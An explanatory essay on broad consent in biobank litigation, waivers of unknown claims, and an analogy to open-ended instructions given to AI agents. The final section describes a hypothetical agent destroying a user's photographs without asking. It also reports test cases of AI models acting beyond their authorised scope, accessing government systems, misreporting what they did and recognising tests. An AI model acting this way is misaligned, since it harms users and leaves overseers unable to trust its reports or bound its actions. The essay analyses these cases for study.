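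The donors learned about these studies by accident in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a tribal leader who had given blood, attended a graduate student's presentation about the samples. According to the plaintiffs' *Tilousi opening brief* (2008), the student admitted that he had no consent to use the samples for research on migration. The university's governing board commissioned an investigation, which documented the wider uses in a January 2004 report. The tribe sued that year, and Tilousi and 52 other members brought a separate case. Their claims included lack of informed consent, fraud and conversion, and the tribe asked for $50 million.

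No judge or jury ever decided whether the researchers had wronged the tribe. Arizona requires anyone suing a public body to send it a letter first, and the trial court ended both suits because it found the plaintiffs' letters inadequate. In November 2008 the Court of Appeals revived the suits, holding that such a letter need not include every fact the sender knows about the alleged wrong (AZAPP Blog's *Havasupai Tribe v. Ariz. Board of Regents* (2008)).

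Arizona State University settled with the Havasupai on 20 April 2010. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, or about $17,000 each. It also agreed to return the blood and to help the tribe obtain scholarships, a high school and a clinic. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* adds that the university would hand over the data from the studies. A New York Times article, reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), reported that 151 samples remained and that the university had already spent $1.7 million fighting the suits. Several legal experts told the newspaper that this seemed to be the first time anyone had received money for the misuse of their DNA.

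Markow defended her work as ethical and said her critics did not understand genetics, where progress often comes from studies that seem to have little to do with a particular disease. Genetics does often progress this way, and the form, read literally, probably does cover schizophrenia research. But people who had heard only about diabetes would have had no reason to read it that way. Even read literally, the form does not obviously permit research on migration, which is not a disorder. Mello and Wolf conclude that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to future genetic research.

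### Newborn blood spots

Hospitals in every US state prick newborns' heels and send a few drops of dried blood to a public laboratory, which tests for rare diseases that need early treatment. Some states kept the leftover blood and let researchers use it, often without telling parents. Parents sued in three of these states, but none tried to stop the screening itself.

In Texas, five parents sued in 2009 over newborn blood spots that the state had stored for years without their consent. The state settled within months and agreed to destroy about five million samples. Journalists then discovered that the state had also given several hundred samples to a US military laboratory for a forensic DNA database.

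Parents in Minnesota had a better legal argument, because their state had a genetic privacy law that required written informed consent. The health department argued that the law did not apply to newborn screening, but in 2011 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the department needed written consent to keep the blood spots or use them for anything other than screening. In a 2014 settlement, the state agreed to destroy about 1.1 million samples and pay $975,000 towards the families' legal costs. The legislature changed the law that year, and the state may now keep and use the spots unless parents object.

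Michigan's case is the closest to a test of broad consent, because the state asks parents after the birth to tick a box if they allow research on the leftover blood. Nine children and their parents sued in 2018, alleging that the state had collected and used the blood without the parents' consent or knowledge (Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Challenges to Dried Blood Spot Use in Michigan Highlight the Role*). They claimed this violated the children's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures and the parents' right to direct their medical care. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but in 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let claims over storage and later use go ahead (JURIST's *Federal appeals court allows parents’ claims against Michigan for storage of baby*, 2019).

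In 2023 the trial judge, Thomas Ludington, ruled largely for the parents. He doubted whether people who tick the box just after childbirth understand what they are allowing (Michigan Public, 2023). The form did not disclose that researchers pay to use the spots, or that the police can obtain them in some circumstances. Both omissions concern who may use the blood and why, which people are supposed to be told when they consent to governance.

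On 25 June 2025 three appeal judges unanimously reversed him (State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025)). They held that storing blood involves no treatment, diagnosis or advice and does not intrude on the body, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan’s Baby Blood Testing System Legal, Sixth Circuit Says* (2025). They also held that research on the spots is not medical care for the child who provided them, so the parents' right to direct that care did not apply (Michigan Public (2025)). The fact that the research does nothing for their child, which may be why parents object to it, therefore defeats their claim. Under the judges' reasoning, it also hardly matters whether the parents understood the box. Before the ruling, the state had already agreed to destroy or return the samples, which gave the parents much of what they wanted.

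### Unjust enrichment and the HeLa cells

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black tobacco farmer with cervical cancer, without asking her permission to use them in research. The cells became the HeLa line, the first human cells to keep growing indefinitely in a laboratory. The hospital says it never profited from them, but many companies have. Lacks had agreed only to treatment, so her case is not about the limits of consent to research.

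Henrietta Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a biotechnology company, for unjust enrichment in 2021, arguing that it kept selling HeLa products long after the cells' origin was widely known. According to the Judge Alexander Williams Jr. Center, Thermo Fisher had two main defences. It argued that the estate had sued too late, because Maryland allows three years to sue after a person first learns of possible grounds, and the family had known about the cells for decades. It also argued that the estate had not shown that the company was anything other than a buyer that had paid fairly and in good faith. The two sides settled in August 2023, before the judge had ruled on either defence.

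Just over a week later, the estate sued Ultragenyx, which uses HeLa cells in developing gene therapies. Ultragenyx replied that the family had sued the wrong defendant, because Johns Hopkins scientists had given the cells away. The company also said it had never sold a consumer product made from them (Law360's *Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells* (2024)). The judge let the case continue, finding that the estate had alleged all the elements of unjust enrichment (ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's immortal cells*). The estate would still have to prove those allegations.

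Two more drug companies settled in 2026, Novartis in February (Fortune, 2026) and Viatris in March. Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reports that the terms with Viatris are confidential and that the Ultragenyx case was still open. The settlements suggest that the companies saw some risk in a trial, although a lawsuit over Henrietta Lacks's cells could also damage their reputations regardless of its legal merit.

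Donors who signed a modern broad consent form would find this claim much harder to make. The brochure in the Washington University case said that participants would receive no payment and could not claim ownership of any resulting product. A donor who agreed to those terms would have difficulty arguing that a company unfairly kept a benefit, unless she first showed that her agreement was invalid.

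### 23andMe and a new owner for the data

23andMe sold DNA tests by post and asked its customers to consent to a wide range of research on their data. It disclosed in its privacy policy that it might transfer their information if it merged or went bankrupt. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held the genetic data of about 15 million people. In June, TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, outbid the drug company Regeneron with an offer of $305 million.

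More than 30 states objected to the sale on privacy grounds. Five of them (California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah) argued that their genetic privacy laws required 23andMe to ask each customer to opt in, according to MedTech Dive. In court, California's lawyer called the deal "a sale of DNA to a third party", as Insurance Journal (2025) reports.

The bankruptcy judge, Brian Walsh, approved the sale on 27 June 2025 and held that customers did not have to consent to it. He also rejected the recommendations of a court-appointed privacy ombudsman (Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*). The parties had structured the deal as a transfer of shares (Bloomberg Government's *23andMe’s Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025)), and TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies, including the right to delete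 data. Walsh therefore thought the deal involved a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense" (OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025)). A lawyer for Oregon was satisfied because the policies, security and management would stay the same.

California appealed. In July a district judge doubted that the state had shown any harm to its residents and noted that customers could still delete their data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. The sale went through that month.

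Walsh's reasoning is close to consent for governance. Customers had agreed to certain rules and a certain kind of organisation, and after the sale they had roughly the same rules under the same founder. The argument would have been weaker for Regeneron, even with identical policies, because Regeneron has its own commercial reasons to use the data. But customers had no say in which bidder won, and TTAM may revise the policies later. The right to delete data mainly helps customers who followed the news. Because Walsh was deciding whether the company could transfer the data, he did not have to decide whether customers' consent to research had been informed.

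In June 2026 an Illinois parent filed a proposed class action claiming that Invitae, a genetic testing company, unlawfully disclosed its patients' genetic information to Labcorp, which bought the company out of bankruptcy for $239 million (Wood 2026, *$239M LabCorp Deal Illegally Shared Genetic Info, Suit Says*). Invitae's patients came for medical tests, so they may have a better argument than 23andMe's research volunteers that they never expected their data to go elsewhere.

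### What donors have won

Claims to own donated tissue failed in California, Florida and Missouri. Disclosure claims can succeed against a doctor who hid a plan, and unjust enrichment has survived early challenges in two cases, but neither produced a judgment that a company had to pay. The Minnesota parents won the clearest ruling, and they had a statute that required consent in so many words. Most of what donors obtained came from settlements:

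| Remedy | Who obtained it | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of samples | Parents in Texas and Minnesota | Published results remained, and researchers also lost the blood of children whose parents would have agreed |
| Return of samples and data | The Havasupai | Nobody could withdraw the knowledge gained from them |
| Money | 41 Havasupai and the Lacks estate | Most of the 200 or more Havasupai donors received none of it |
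| New rules | Parents in Texas and Minnesota, through new state laws | Minnesota now treats a parent's silence as permission |

The destruction of samples in Texas is a practical argument for asking for consent first. A few parents sued, and the state lost a collection of millions of samples because it could not show that anyone had agreed to the research. An ordinary broad consent form might have saved most of them.

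None of these cases produced a final ruling on whether a signed broad consent form is valid consent to a study that nobody has yet designed. Moore and Lacks had never agreed to research on their cells. The Havasupai had signed a broad form, but their case settled before any court ruled on the form. Ludington doubted the Michigan form, but the appeals court did not uphold his view.

Such a ruling would need a donor who signed a broad form, learned of an objectionable study before the time limit for suing expired, could show a legal injury and refused to settle. A university has good reason to settle, since a ruling against its form could put every sample collected under it in doubt. Washington University did take its case to judgment, but it was asking the court to decide who owned the samples, and its form called them a gift.

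## Waivers and releases of unknown future claims

Some consent forms, including those in the Washington University case, ask donors to give up claims. A claim is a right to a remedy, usually money, from someone who has done wrong. Courts have long had to decide what happens when people give up claims they could not have identified when they signed.

A donor's consent to a study makes the study permissible. If she only waives her claims, a wrong done to her is still a wrong, but she can no longer do much about it in court.

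Suppose that a Californian university asks the woman who gave blood in 2006 to sign this clause: "I release the university from all claims, known or unknown, that I have now or may have later." Its effect depends heavily on when she signs it:

- **A release:** she signs to settle a dispute over something the university has already done.
- **A pre-injury waiver:** she signs the clause as part of her consent form, before anything has gone wrong.
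- **A waiver of statutory rights:** she works for the university and signs away legal protection against how it may treat her later.

### Claims that already exist

Suppose the university mistakenly sent her medical records to a drug company in 2020. She complained, accepted $5,000 and signed the clause in 2021. In 2023 she discovered that the university had also sent her records to an insurer in 2019.

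Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, a general release does not cover a claim that the person signing neither knew of nor suspected, if knowing of it would have materially affected the settlement (Justia, *CA Civ Code § 1542*, 2022). A woman who settled for $5,000 without knowing about an insurer would surely have asked for more if she had known, so section 1542 preserves the claim she didn't know about.

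But she can also waive section 1542. The agreement must include the section's wording, and the parties must acknowledge that they are giving up its protection, according to Cooley's *California Legislature Amends Required Civil Code Section 1542 Language* (2019). In *Jefferson v. Department of Youth Authority*, a Supreme Court of California case, the injured worker's settlement quoted the section, waived it and extended the release to "unknown and unanticipated" injuries from the accident. Such waivers have become so common that they appear in settlements outside California, according to *Please Release Me, Let Me Go*, a law journal article.

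A section 1542 waiver warns the person signing that she may have claims she hasn't thought of, but doesn't identify them. The Common Rule's statement that a donor might have refused some of the studies works in much the same way. The warning is useful to someone whose lawyer can ask what else may have happened and hold out for more money, but much less useful to someone who takes it for legal boilerplate. It is weaker still in a class action, where one settlement can bind thousands of people who never signed it. Foley & Lardner's *Utilizing California Civil Code Section 1542 Waivers in Class Action Settlement Agreements* reports that judges are increasingly concerned about these waivers when deciding whether to approve such settlements.

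English law has no equivalent of section 1542, so judges have to work out what the parties meant. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Bank of Credit and Commerce International SA v Ali (No. 1)* (2001). In 1990 the bank made Mr Naeem redundant and paid him £9,910.79, including £2,772.50 for signing a form that settled all claims "that exist or may exist". A year later the bank collapsed, and the public learned that much of its business had been corrupt. Naeem sought damages because the stigma of having worked there made it harder to find another job. The law did not yet recognise such a claim when he signed.

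Most of the judges held that the release did not cover the claim. Lord Bingham accepted that people can give up claims they could not have imagined if the wording makes that intention plain, but said that courts should be very slow to infer this. Lord Nicholls reasoned that even a very broad release usually covers only the subject the parties were settling. A partner who settles the firm's final accounts, for example, takes the risk that his share will later prove to have been understated. Lord Nicholls and Lord Hoffmann also thought that a party who knows of a claim, and knows that the other side does not, may be unable to rely on a general release. They called taking a release in those circumstances sharp practice.

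In *Maranello Rosso Limited v Lohomij BV* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that a clearly worded release can cover even claims of dishonesty that the party giving it did not know about. A company had bought a collection of classic cars and accused the auction house Bonhams of selling some of them badly. It settled all claims connected with the collection, "whether or not known", in return for more time to repay a loan and the waiver of a €13.6 million fee. The company later alleged that Bonhams and the lender had conspired against it. The court held that the release covered these allegations because they concerned the same events. The trial judge had rejected an argument about sharp practice, noting that both sides had lawyers and equal bargaining power.

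An English court would therefore probably hold that the donor had given up her claim over the insurer, since that claim also concerns what the university did with her records. The court might decide otherwise if the university had known about the insurer in 2021 and had not told her.

### Waivers signed before any injury

In 1956 Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center, a research hospital, and signed an admission form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them with care. He later sued over his treatment. He had been in great pain and under sedation when he signed, but a jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the release meant.

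In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California struck down the release anyway, because it affected the public interest. The court listed six typical features of such agreements, not all of which have to be present:

- The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great public importance, which is often a practical necessity.
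- It offers the service to anyone, or to anyone who meets its standards.
- It therefore has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- It uses a standard contract and does not let customers pay more to keep their protection against negligence.
- Customers place themselves or their property under its control, and so at risk from its carelessness.

The hospital admitted only patients whose treatment would serve its research and teaching, but the court held that it still offered its services to everyone who qualified.

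If the university had put its clause on the 2006 consent form, these factors would have helped the donor less than they helped Tunkl. The donor was healthy and could have refused to give blood without losing anything she needed. A patient whose tumour goes into a hospital's research collection is in a position much closer to Tunkl's, especially if the clause was among the admission papers.

US courts often enforce waivers for activities that people can easily do without, such as parachuting, but they limit the kinds of fault that a waiver can excuse. Section 195 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, treats a term as unenforceable if it excuses harm caused intentionally or recklessly. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) concerned a girl with a developmental disability who drowned at a city-run summer camp. The Supreme Court of California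 held that releases generally cannot excuse future gross negligence. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

### The ban on exculpatory wording in research

Section 46.116 of the Common Rule bans exculpatory wording from consent forms for research the rule covers. Such wording makes a participant waive her legal rights, or releases the researchers, sponsor or institution from liability for negligence. The ban extends to wording that only appears to do so, because a participant who believes she cannot sue is unlikely to try. The university therefore could not put its clause on the consent form, even if a court applying Tunkl's factors would have enforced it.

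Open breaches of this ban seem to be rare. *Research-Related Injury Compensation Policies of U.S. Research Institutions* (Resnik, Parasidis and colleagues, 2014) compared the policies of 127 institutions in 2000 with those of 169 in 2012. Explicit waivers appeared in 0.9% of policies in 2000 and 0.6% in 2012. Wording that a lawyer might reasonably read as a waiver was much more common, appearing in 32.7% in 2000 and 21.2% in 2012, though the difference between the two years was not statistically significant. Among institutions with data for both years, 10.9% had added such wording since 2000.

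These figures probably overstate how often institutions broke the rule. Some of the doubtful wording only stated that the institution had not set aside money for compensation. When a study carries more than minimal risk, the regulations require the consent form to state whether compensation is available. About half of the institutions offered none in 2012, so their forms had to include a similar statement to be accurate. Permitted wording is also hard to distinguish from prohibited wording, since the two people who classified the policies disagreed about a fifth of them.

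Resnik and colleagues are still right to worry that participants may wrongly conclude they cannot sue. Institutions can easily prevent this by adding a statement to the form that signing it does not waive any legal rights, as some already did.

### Rights against future discrimination

Suppose the donor also works for the university and signs the clause at 60 to settle a dispute over unpaid overtime. Two years later the university refuses to promote her because of her age.

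The US Supreme Court addressed waivers of this kind in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver Co.* (1974). Harrell Alexander, a Black factory worker, said his employer had fired him because of his race. His union took the complaint to arbitration under its contract with the company, and he lost. The lower courts held that the arbitration prevented him from suing under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed, stating that "there can be no prospective waiver" of Title VII rights. It accepted that a worker may give up an existing claim in a voluntary settlement. Later decisions have let employers require arbitration of future claims, but workers still have those claims, which an arbitrator decides instead of a court.

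The US age discrimination statute has spelled out a similar limit since Congress amended it in 1990. When a worker gives up claims under it, the waiver counts as knowing and voluntary only if, among other things:

- the agreement is written so that she can understand it, and mentions her rights under the statute;
- it does not waive claims that arise after she signs;
- she receives something of value that she was not already entitled to;
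- the employer advises her in writing to consult a lawyer;
- she has at least 21 days to consider it, and seven days to change her mind after signing.

The donor can therefore sue over the promotion. The clause might also fail to release the age claims she already had in 2021, because it was written to cover future ones as well.

British law is more permissive. Ian Clifford, an IBM employee who was too ill to work, settled a grievance in 2013. IBM moved him to a plan that paid about £54,000 a year, less state benefits, until he was 65. In return, he waived claims for disability discrimination, including future ones connected with the grievance or the move. In 2022 he claimed that IBM had discriminated against him by not reviewing or raising his payments. In *Mr Ian Clifford v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the waiver barred the claim.

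The tribunal followed a 2023 decision of Scotland's Court of Session about a ship's officer named Bathgate. Under the Equality Act 2010, a settlement must relate to "the particular complaint". The Court of Session held that a worker can waive future claims if the agreement clearly identifies their type. A waiver of "all claims" by the donor would not be enough, but she might be able to waive future claims for age discrimination if she had independent legal advice.

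The judge whom the Court of Session overruled saw little difference between waiving everything and waiving a long list of every type of claim. He had a point, because a worker who reads "age discrimination" in such a list still does not know what her employer will do. Manson would answer that all consent covers types of action. Clifford's waiver is easier to defend than Bathgate's because it covered only later claims linked to a dispute he knew about, and the plan's terms warned him that increases were at IBM's discretion. According to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom*, the first tribunal in Clifford's case said that waiving claims over future sexual harassment would be contrary to public policy, but the appeal tribunal did not comment on that limit.

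### What makes courts honour an open-ended surrender

The signer's knowledge matters less in these cases than the debate over broad consent would suggest. The court refused to enforce Tunkl's release even though a jury found that he knew, or should have known, what he was signing, while the car company's release was enforced even though the company knew nothing of the alleged conspiracy.

Timing explains more of the difference. A release the donor signs in 2021 can't make the university more careless in 2019, when it sent her records to the insurer. If she signs the same clause in 2006, she weakens the university's reasons to be careful for as long as it holds her blood. The 2021 release also covers a more limited set of possible claims, because the events are over, even if their effects get worse.

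Timing also affects which kinds of fault a person can excuse. The car company could give up claims over past fraud, but a court would not enforce an agreement that let Bonhams defraud it the following year.

Payment and legal advice help to show that someone knowingly took a risk. The car company and Clifford each had legal advice and received far more than a token sum. Naeem accepted £2,772.50 for signing, but his only recorded advice was a short interview with a conciliation official, and payment alone was not enough for the bank. Bargaining power also matters, because a company with a rival offer or a strong legal claim can negotiate, while a patient in pain usually cannot.

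### Irrevocable releases and revocable consent

By these standards, broad consent to research looks weak. It concerns future conduct, and donors usually receive neither payment nor independent advice. But a donor gives up less than someone who signs a pre-injury waiver, because she keeps her claims if the biobank handles her data carelessly. She can also withdraw:

| | Release of existing claims | Revocable consent to research |
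|---|---|---|
| What she gives up | Her right to sue over past events | Her objection to future uses within the scope |
| What she usually receives | Money or another benefit | No payment |
| Whether she can change her mind | No, apart from short periods such as the seven days for US age claims | Yes, for future uses |
| Why | The other side paid for an end to the dispute | The biobank can keep finding new uses |

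A release would be of little use to the university if the donor could cancel it after spending the money. A biobank also makes plans that rely on its donors' consent, but it loses much less when one of them leaves. Few participants left UK Biobank even after the 2026 data sale. A biobank therefore has a much weaker case for holding donors to their original decision.

Once a biobank destroys the link between a donor and her sample, her permission is as final as a release, but it covers studies that nobody has yet designed. A biobank that plans to destroy the link should first give donors a chance to withdraw their samples.

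## Giving open-ended instructions to an AI agent

A person can also give a wide permission without signing anything, by telling an AI agent to do a job and leaving the details to it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools, accounts or files. Suppose that in 2026 the woman who gave blood in 2006 connects an agent to her email and bank card and types "sort out my subscriptions". Within 15 minutes, the agent cancels a magazine, moves her phone to a cheaper two-year contract, and cancels a cloud storage plan that holds the only copies of her sister's photographs.

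Each of these acts is a way of sorting out subscriptions. Her instruction has much the same parts as her consent to the biobank:

| Part of the arrangement | Biobank | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The donor | The user |
| What she hands over | A sample and linked records | Access to her email, card and accounts |
| What she permits | "Health-related research" | "Sort out my subscriptions" |
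| What happens later | Studies | Cancellations, payments and messages |
| Who checks | An access committee | The user if she looks, the developer's monitoring software, or nobody |
| How she gets out | Withdrawal | Stopping the agent and undoing what it did |

### What carries over from donor consent

The donor and the user both set the scope of a permission before anyone knew which acts would fall under it, so someone or something else has to settle the details. Manson's defence of broad consent therefore applies to the user too, because she permitted a type of action and did not have to name the magazine to authorise cancelling it.

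*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), a paper on AI, judges consent in three ways. As a social act, consent gives another party power, for instance by dropping any moral objection to that party "acting as specified". As a state of mind, it is valid only if the person can reason about it, pays full attention and has true beliefs that include the relevant facts. In practice, it also requires that no rule forbids it and that the other party has not misled or dominated the person giving it. The user's consent meets the practical conditions but is weaker in the other two ways, because she specified very little and had forgotten about the photographs.

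A donor permits research but cannot demand any, whereas the user is giving an order and loses out if the agent interprets it too narrowly. If the agent asked her about every free trial, it would save her little work. A wide scope therefore serves the user, while in a biobank it mainly serves researchers. This makes an open-ended instruction easier to defend than a broad consent form, as long as the agent interprets it roughly as she would.

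### Where the comparison weakens

CIOMS accepts broad consent because nobody can describe the later research when the donor gives her sample. That reason doesn't apply to the storage plan, because the agent had processed the company's cancellation page, which says that files are deleted after 30 days. The user was probably near her phone, and one question would have saved the photographs. Her case is closer to that of Moore, whose doctor allegedly had a research plan and kept it from him. The agent's developer can justify not asking only by saying that questions are a nuisance. That is a good reason for the agent to cancel the magazine without asking, but a poor reason to do the same with the storage plan.

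Some effects will still surprise everybody, and for these she is in much the same position as the donor. For example, the new phone contract might come with a new number and lock her out of a bank account that sends security codes to the old one.

An agent also decides whether its instruction covers the action it has selected. At UK Biobank, by contrast, somebody other than the applicant decides whether a study falls within the participants' consent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia that raised this problem. They say that an agent with broad privileges becomes both the means of access and the control over access.

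Developers can write rules for the agent, but the model still has to apply them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes prompts that OpenAI suggests for its newest agent model. They tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, say what it assumed and keep working, but to check with the user when the scope changes significantly or before it does anything irreversible or destructive. This is sensible advice, but cancelling the storage plan is reversible for 30 days and irreversible after that, so whether the photographs are lost depends on how the model classifies the cancellation.

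An AI agent's speed makes its actions harder to check. UK Biobank released data to more than 4,000 projects in about twelve years, or roughly one a day. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take 4,000 actions in about eleven hours. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a human supervisor may see only the final output and miss an important earlier step, such as a message to another service.

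The agent's actions also affect people who gave it no instructions. The user can waive only her own rights, so her sister is in a similar position to a donor's relatives. But an ethics committee in principle considers relatives before a genetic study begins, whereas nobody considered the sister before the agent cancelled the plan.

Website owners are third parties too, and many use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to keep out of certain pages. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, cites a 2025 survey of 30 agents. Only 6 had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect the file, while 16 had no clear statement. Kadaboina infers that agents are unlikely to honour more complicated terms either. The figures only weakly support this inference, because a developer's silence about robots.txt does not show that its agent ignores the file.

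### What agency law adds

Courts have long dealt with open-ended instructions between people through the common law of agency, which covers anyone who acts for someone else (the principal), such as an estate agent or a company's buyer. The agent has authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This includes implied authority for the ordinary steps a task needs. She also owes fiduciary duties, which require her to put the principal's interests before her own, and must pass on facts the principal would want to know.

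Suppose the user had given the same instruction to a human assistant. The assistant could cancel a magazine that her employer had not opened for a year. She could not reasonably believe that her employer wanted to destroy the family photographs, so cancelling the storage plan would exceed her authority even though the wording of the instruction covers it. She would also have to mention the 30-day limit, and she could not base her choice of phone contract on a commission the phone company paid her.

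Agency law has a better standard for vague permissions than the one most biobanks use. An agent has to work out what this particular person would want, using the wording of the permission as evidence. A biobank's access committee mainly checks whether a study fits the wording of the consent form, and "health-related research" covers a great many studies. The European Data Protection Board comes closer to agency law when it tells biobanks to check whether donors would reasonably expect a project.

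Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents, and analyses four problems: the agent has information that the principal lacks, its authority may be unclear, its loyalty is uncertain, and it may pass work to other agents. All four could arise with the subscriptions, for instance if the agent handed the phone contract to a price comparison service's own agent. Kolt mainly borrows the law's concepts and vocabulary, and argues that the usual legal and economic remedies might not work on AI agents. An employer can dismiss a careless assistant or sue her for the loss, but neither threat has an obvious equivalent for software.

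*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists and lawyers both accept that no instruction is complete, and that the legal idea of implied authority resembles the engineering goal of building a system that does what its user would want. But computer scientists have given much less attention to loyalty, disclosure and third parties. These gaps matter most when the agent spends money, because a shopping agent can follow its instruction perfectly and still favour the seller that pays its developer.

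The law may also treat the user as a principal without giving her a principal's protection. According to Kadaboina, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, binds people to contracts their electronic agents form, even contracts they don't know about. The user could therefore owe the phone company two years of payments, while the software that signed her up owes her no duties. Courts or legislators could close this gap by placing an agent's duties on the developer, which has money and can change the software.

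### The consent gap

Pistilli and Trevelin's *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a "consent gap" in AI, which concerns the data people hand over more than the instructions they give. One of the difficulties is an "autonomy trap". Consent is supposed to be an exercise of autonomy, but consenting to the use of data in AI can reduce a person's autonomy later. A system may use the data to make predictions that limit her options in an unrelated part of her life, or to imitate her voice or writing style.

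An agent looking for a user's subscriptions has to go through a mailbox that also contains letters from her doctor. Jenkins and colleagues point out that agents are useful partly because they keep information from one task to the next, and that information stored today may later serve purposes nobody foresaw. If the developer keeps what the agent found, the user has in effect given broad consent to the use of her data, without a leaflet, a nurse or a committee, and may not have noticed. The comparison with the biobank is close for her data, though not for the storage plan, because nobody can yet say how the data will be used.

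Kadaboina uses the same phrase for a gap between agents. When the user's agent deals with the phone company's agent, it accepts the company's terms, but the common technical protocols don't record whether it evaluated those terms or kept to them. People often don't evaluate terms either. Kadaboina once built a system at a consumer technology company that recorded which version of its terms each user had accepted, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen.

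### Whether the harm has a limit

A donor's consent to uses that nobody can yet describe seemed valid only if the possible harm was limited, the delegate was faithful and she could actually withdraw. How much harm an agent can do depends much more on its access than on its instruction, just as a donor's risk of a leak depends more on the biobank than on the study. The user mentioned only subscriptions, but anyone who controls her mailbox can probably reset the passwords to her other accounts.

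If the user had given the agent a list of her subscriptions and a payment card with £50 on it, she could have understood the worst that might happen to her money. Because she gave it her whole mailbox and an ordinary bank card, she probably could not, and few people would try to work it out before typing a four-word request. A spending limit would not have protected the photographs, because cancelling the plan cost nothing.

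### Whether the agent is faithful

The clearest evidence on this condition in 2026 comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, an OpenAI model meant to complete harder tasks without human help. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's October launch. In internal tests, the model had gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. At times it had also failed to report accurately what it had or had not done.

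In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that it gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but got worse at staying within scope. A user who asks an agent to cancel her gym membership wants it to persist if the gym hides its cancellation page, but not to invent a medical excuse for her.

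Agents do seem to exceed their scope when they meet obstacles. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which summarises a Live Science article, describes an OpenAI agent assigned to research Australian government spending on healthcare. After running into difficulties on 18 June, it logged into a statistics service and got into three more government systems. The statistics service held aggregate data, separate from individual claims. The same summary reports that agents took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set.

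These cases don't show how often an agent would exceed an instruction about subscriptions. The institute was testing hacking skills, and Mint notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI has not published a failure rate for GPT-6.1 Astra that would allow a comparison. Its decision to hold the model back also counts as a check that worked, and users did not have to carry it out.

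Results for the models that OpenAI did release are mixed:

- **GPT-6 Astra (September).** OpenAI said that it kept to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything in that test was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks.
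- **GPT-6.1 Terra (October).** This cheaper model operates desktop software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra (November).** It came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

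Most of these comparisons are with earlier OpenAI models and come from OpenAI's own tests. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says of models still in research that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and so restricts what they can access.

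A faithful delegate also needs an independent check. Kadaboina proposes that an agent record, before each action, which clause of the other party's terms applied, what it decided and why. This record would give an auditor far more information than a signature does. But the agent writes the reasons itself, a limitation Kadaboina acknowledges, and GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults included inaccurate reports. A log of payments from the user's bank would be less detailed but more trustworthy.

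### Stopping and undoing

The user can stop an agent faster than a donor can leave a biobank, often with one click. Stopping it prevents later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If she objects the next day, the result depends on what the agent has done:

| What the agent did | What she can recover |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the magazine | The subscription, perhaps at a higher price |
| Signed a two-year phone contract | Her money, if the contract or the law allows a cooling-off period |
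| Cancelled the storage plan | The photographs, for 30 days |
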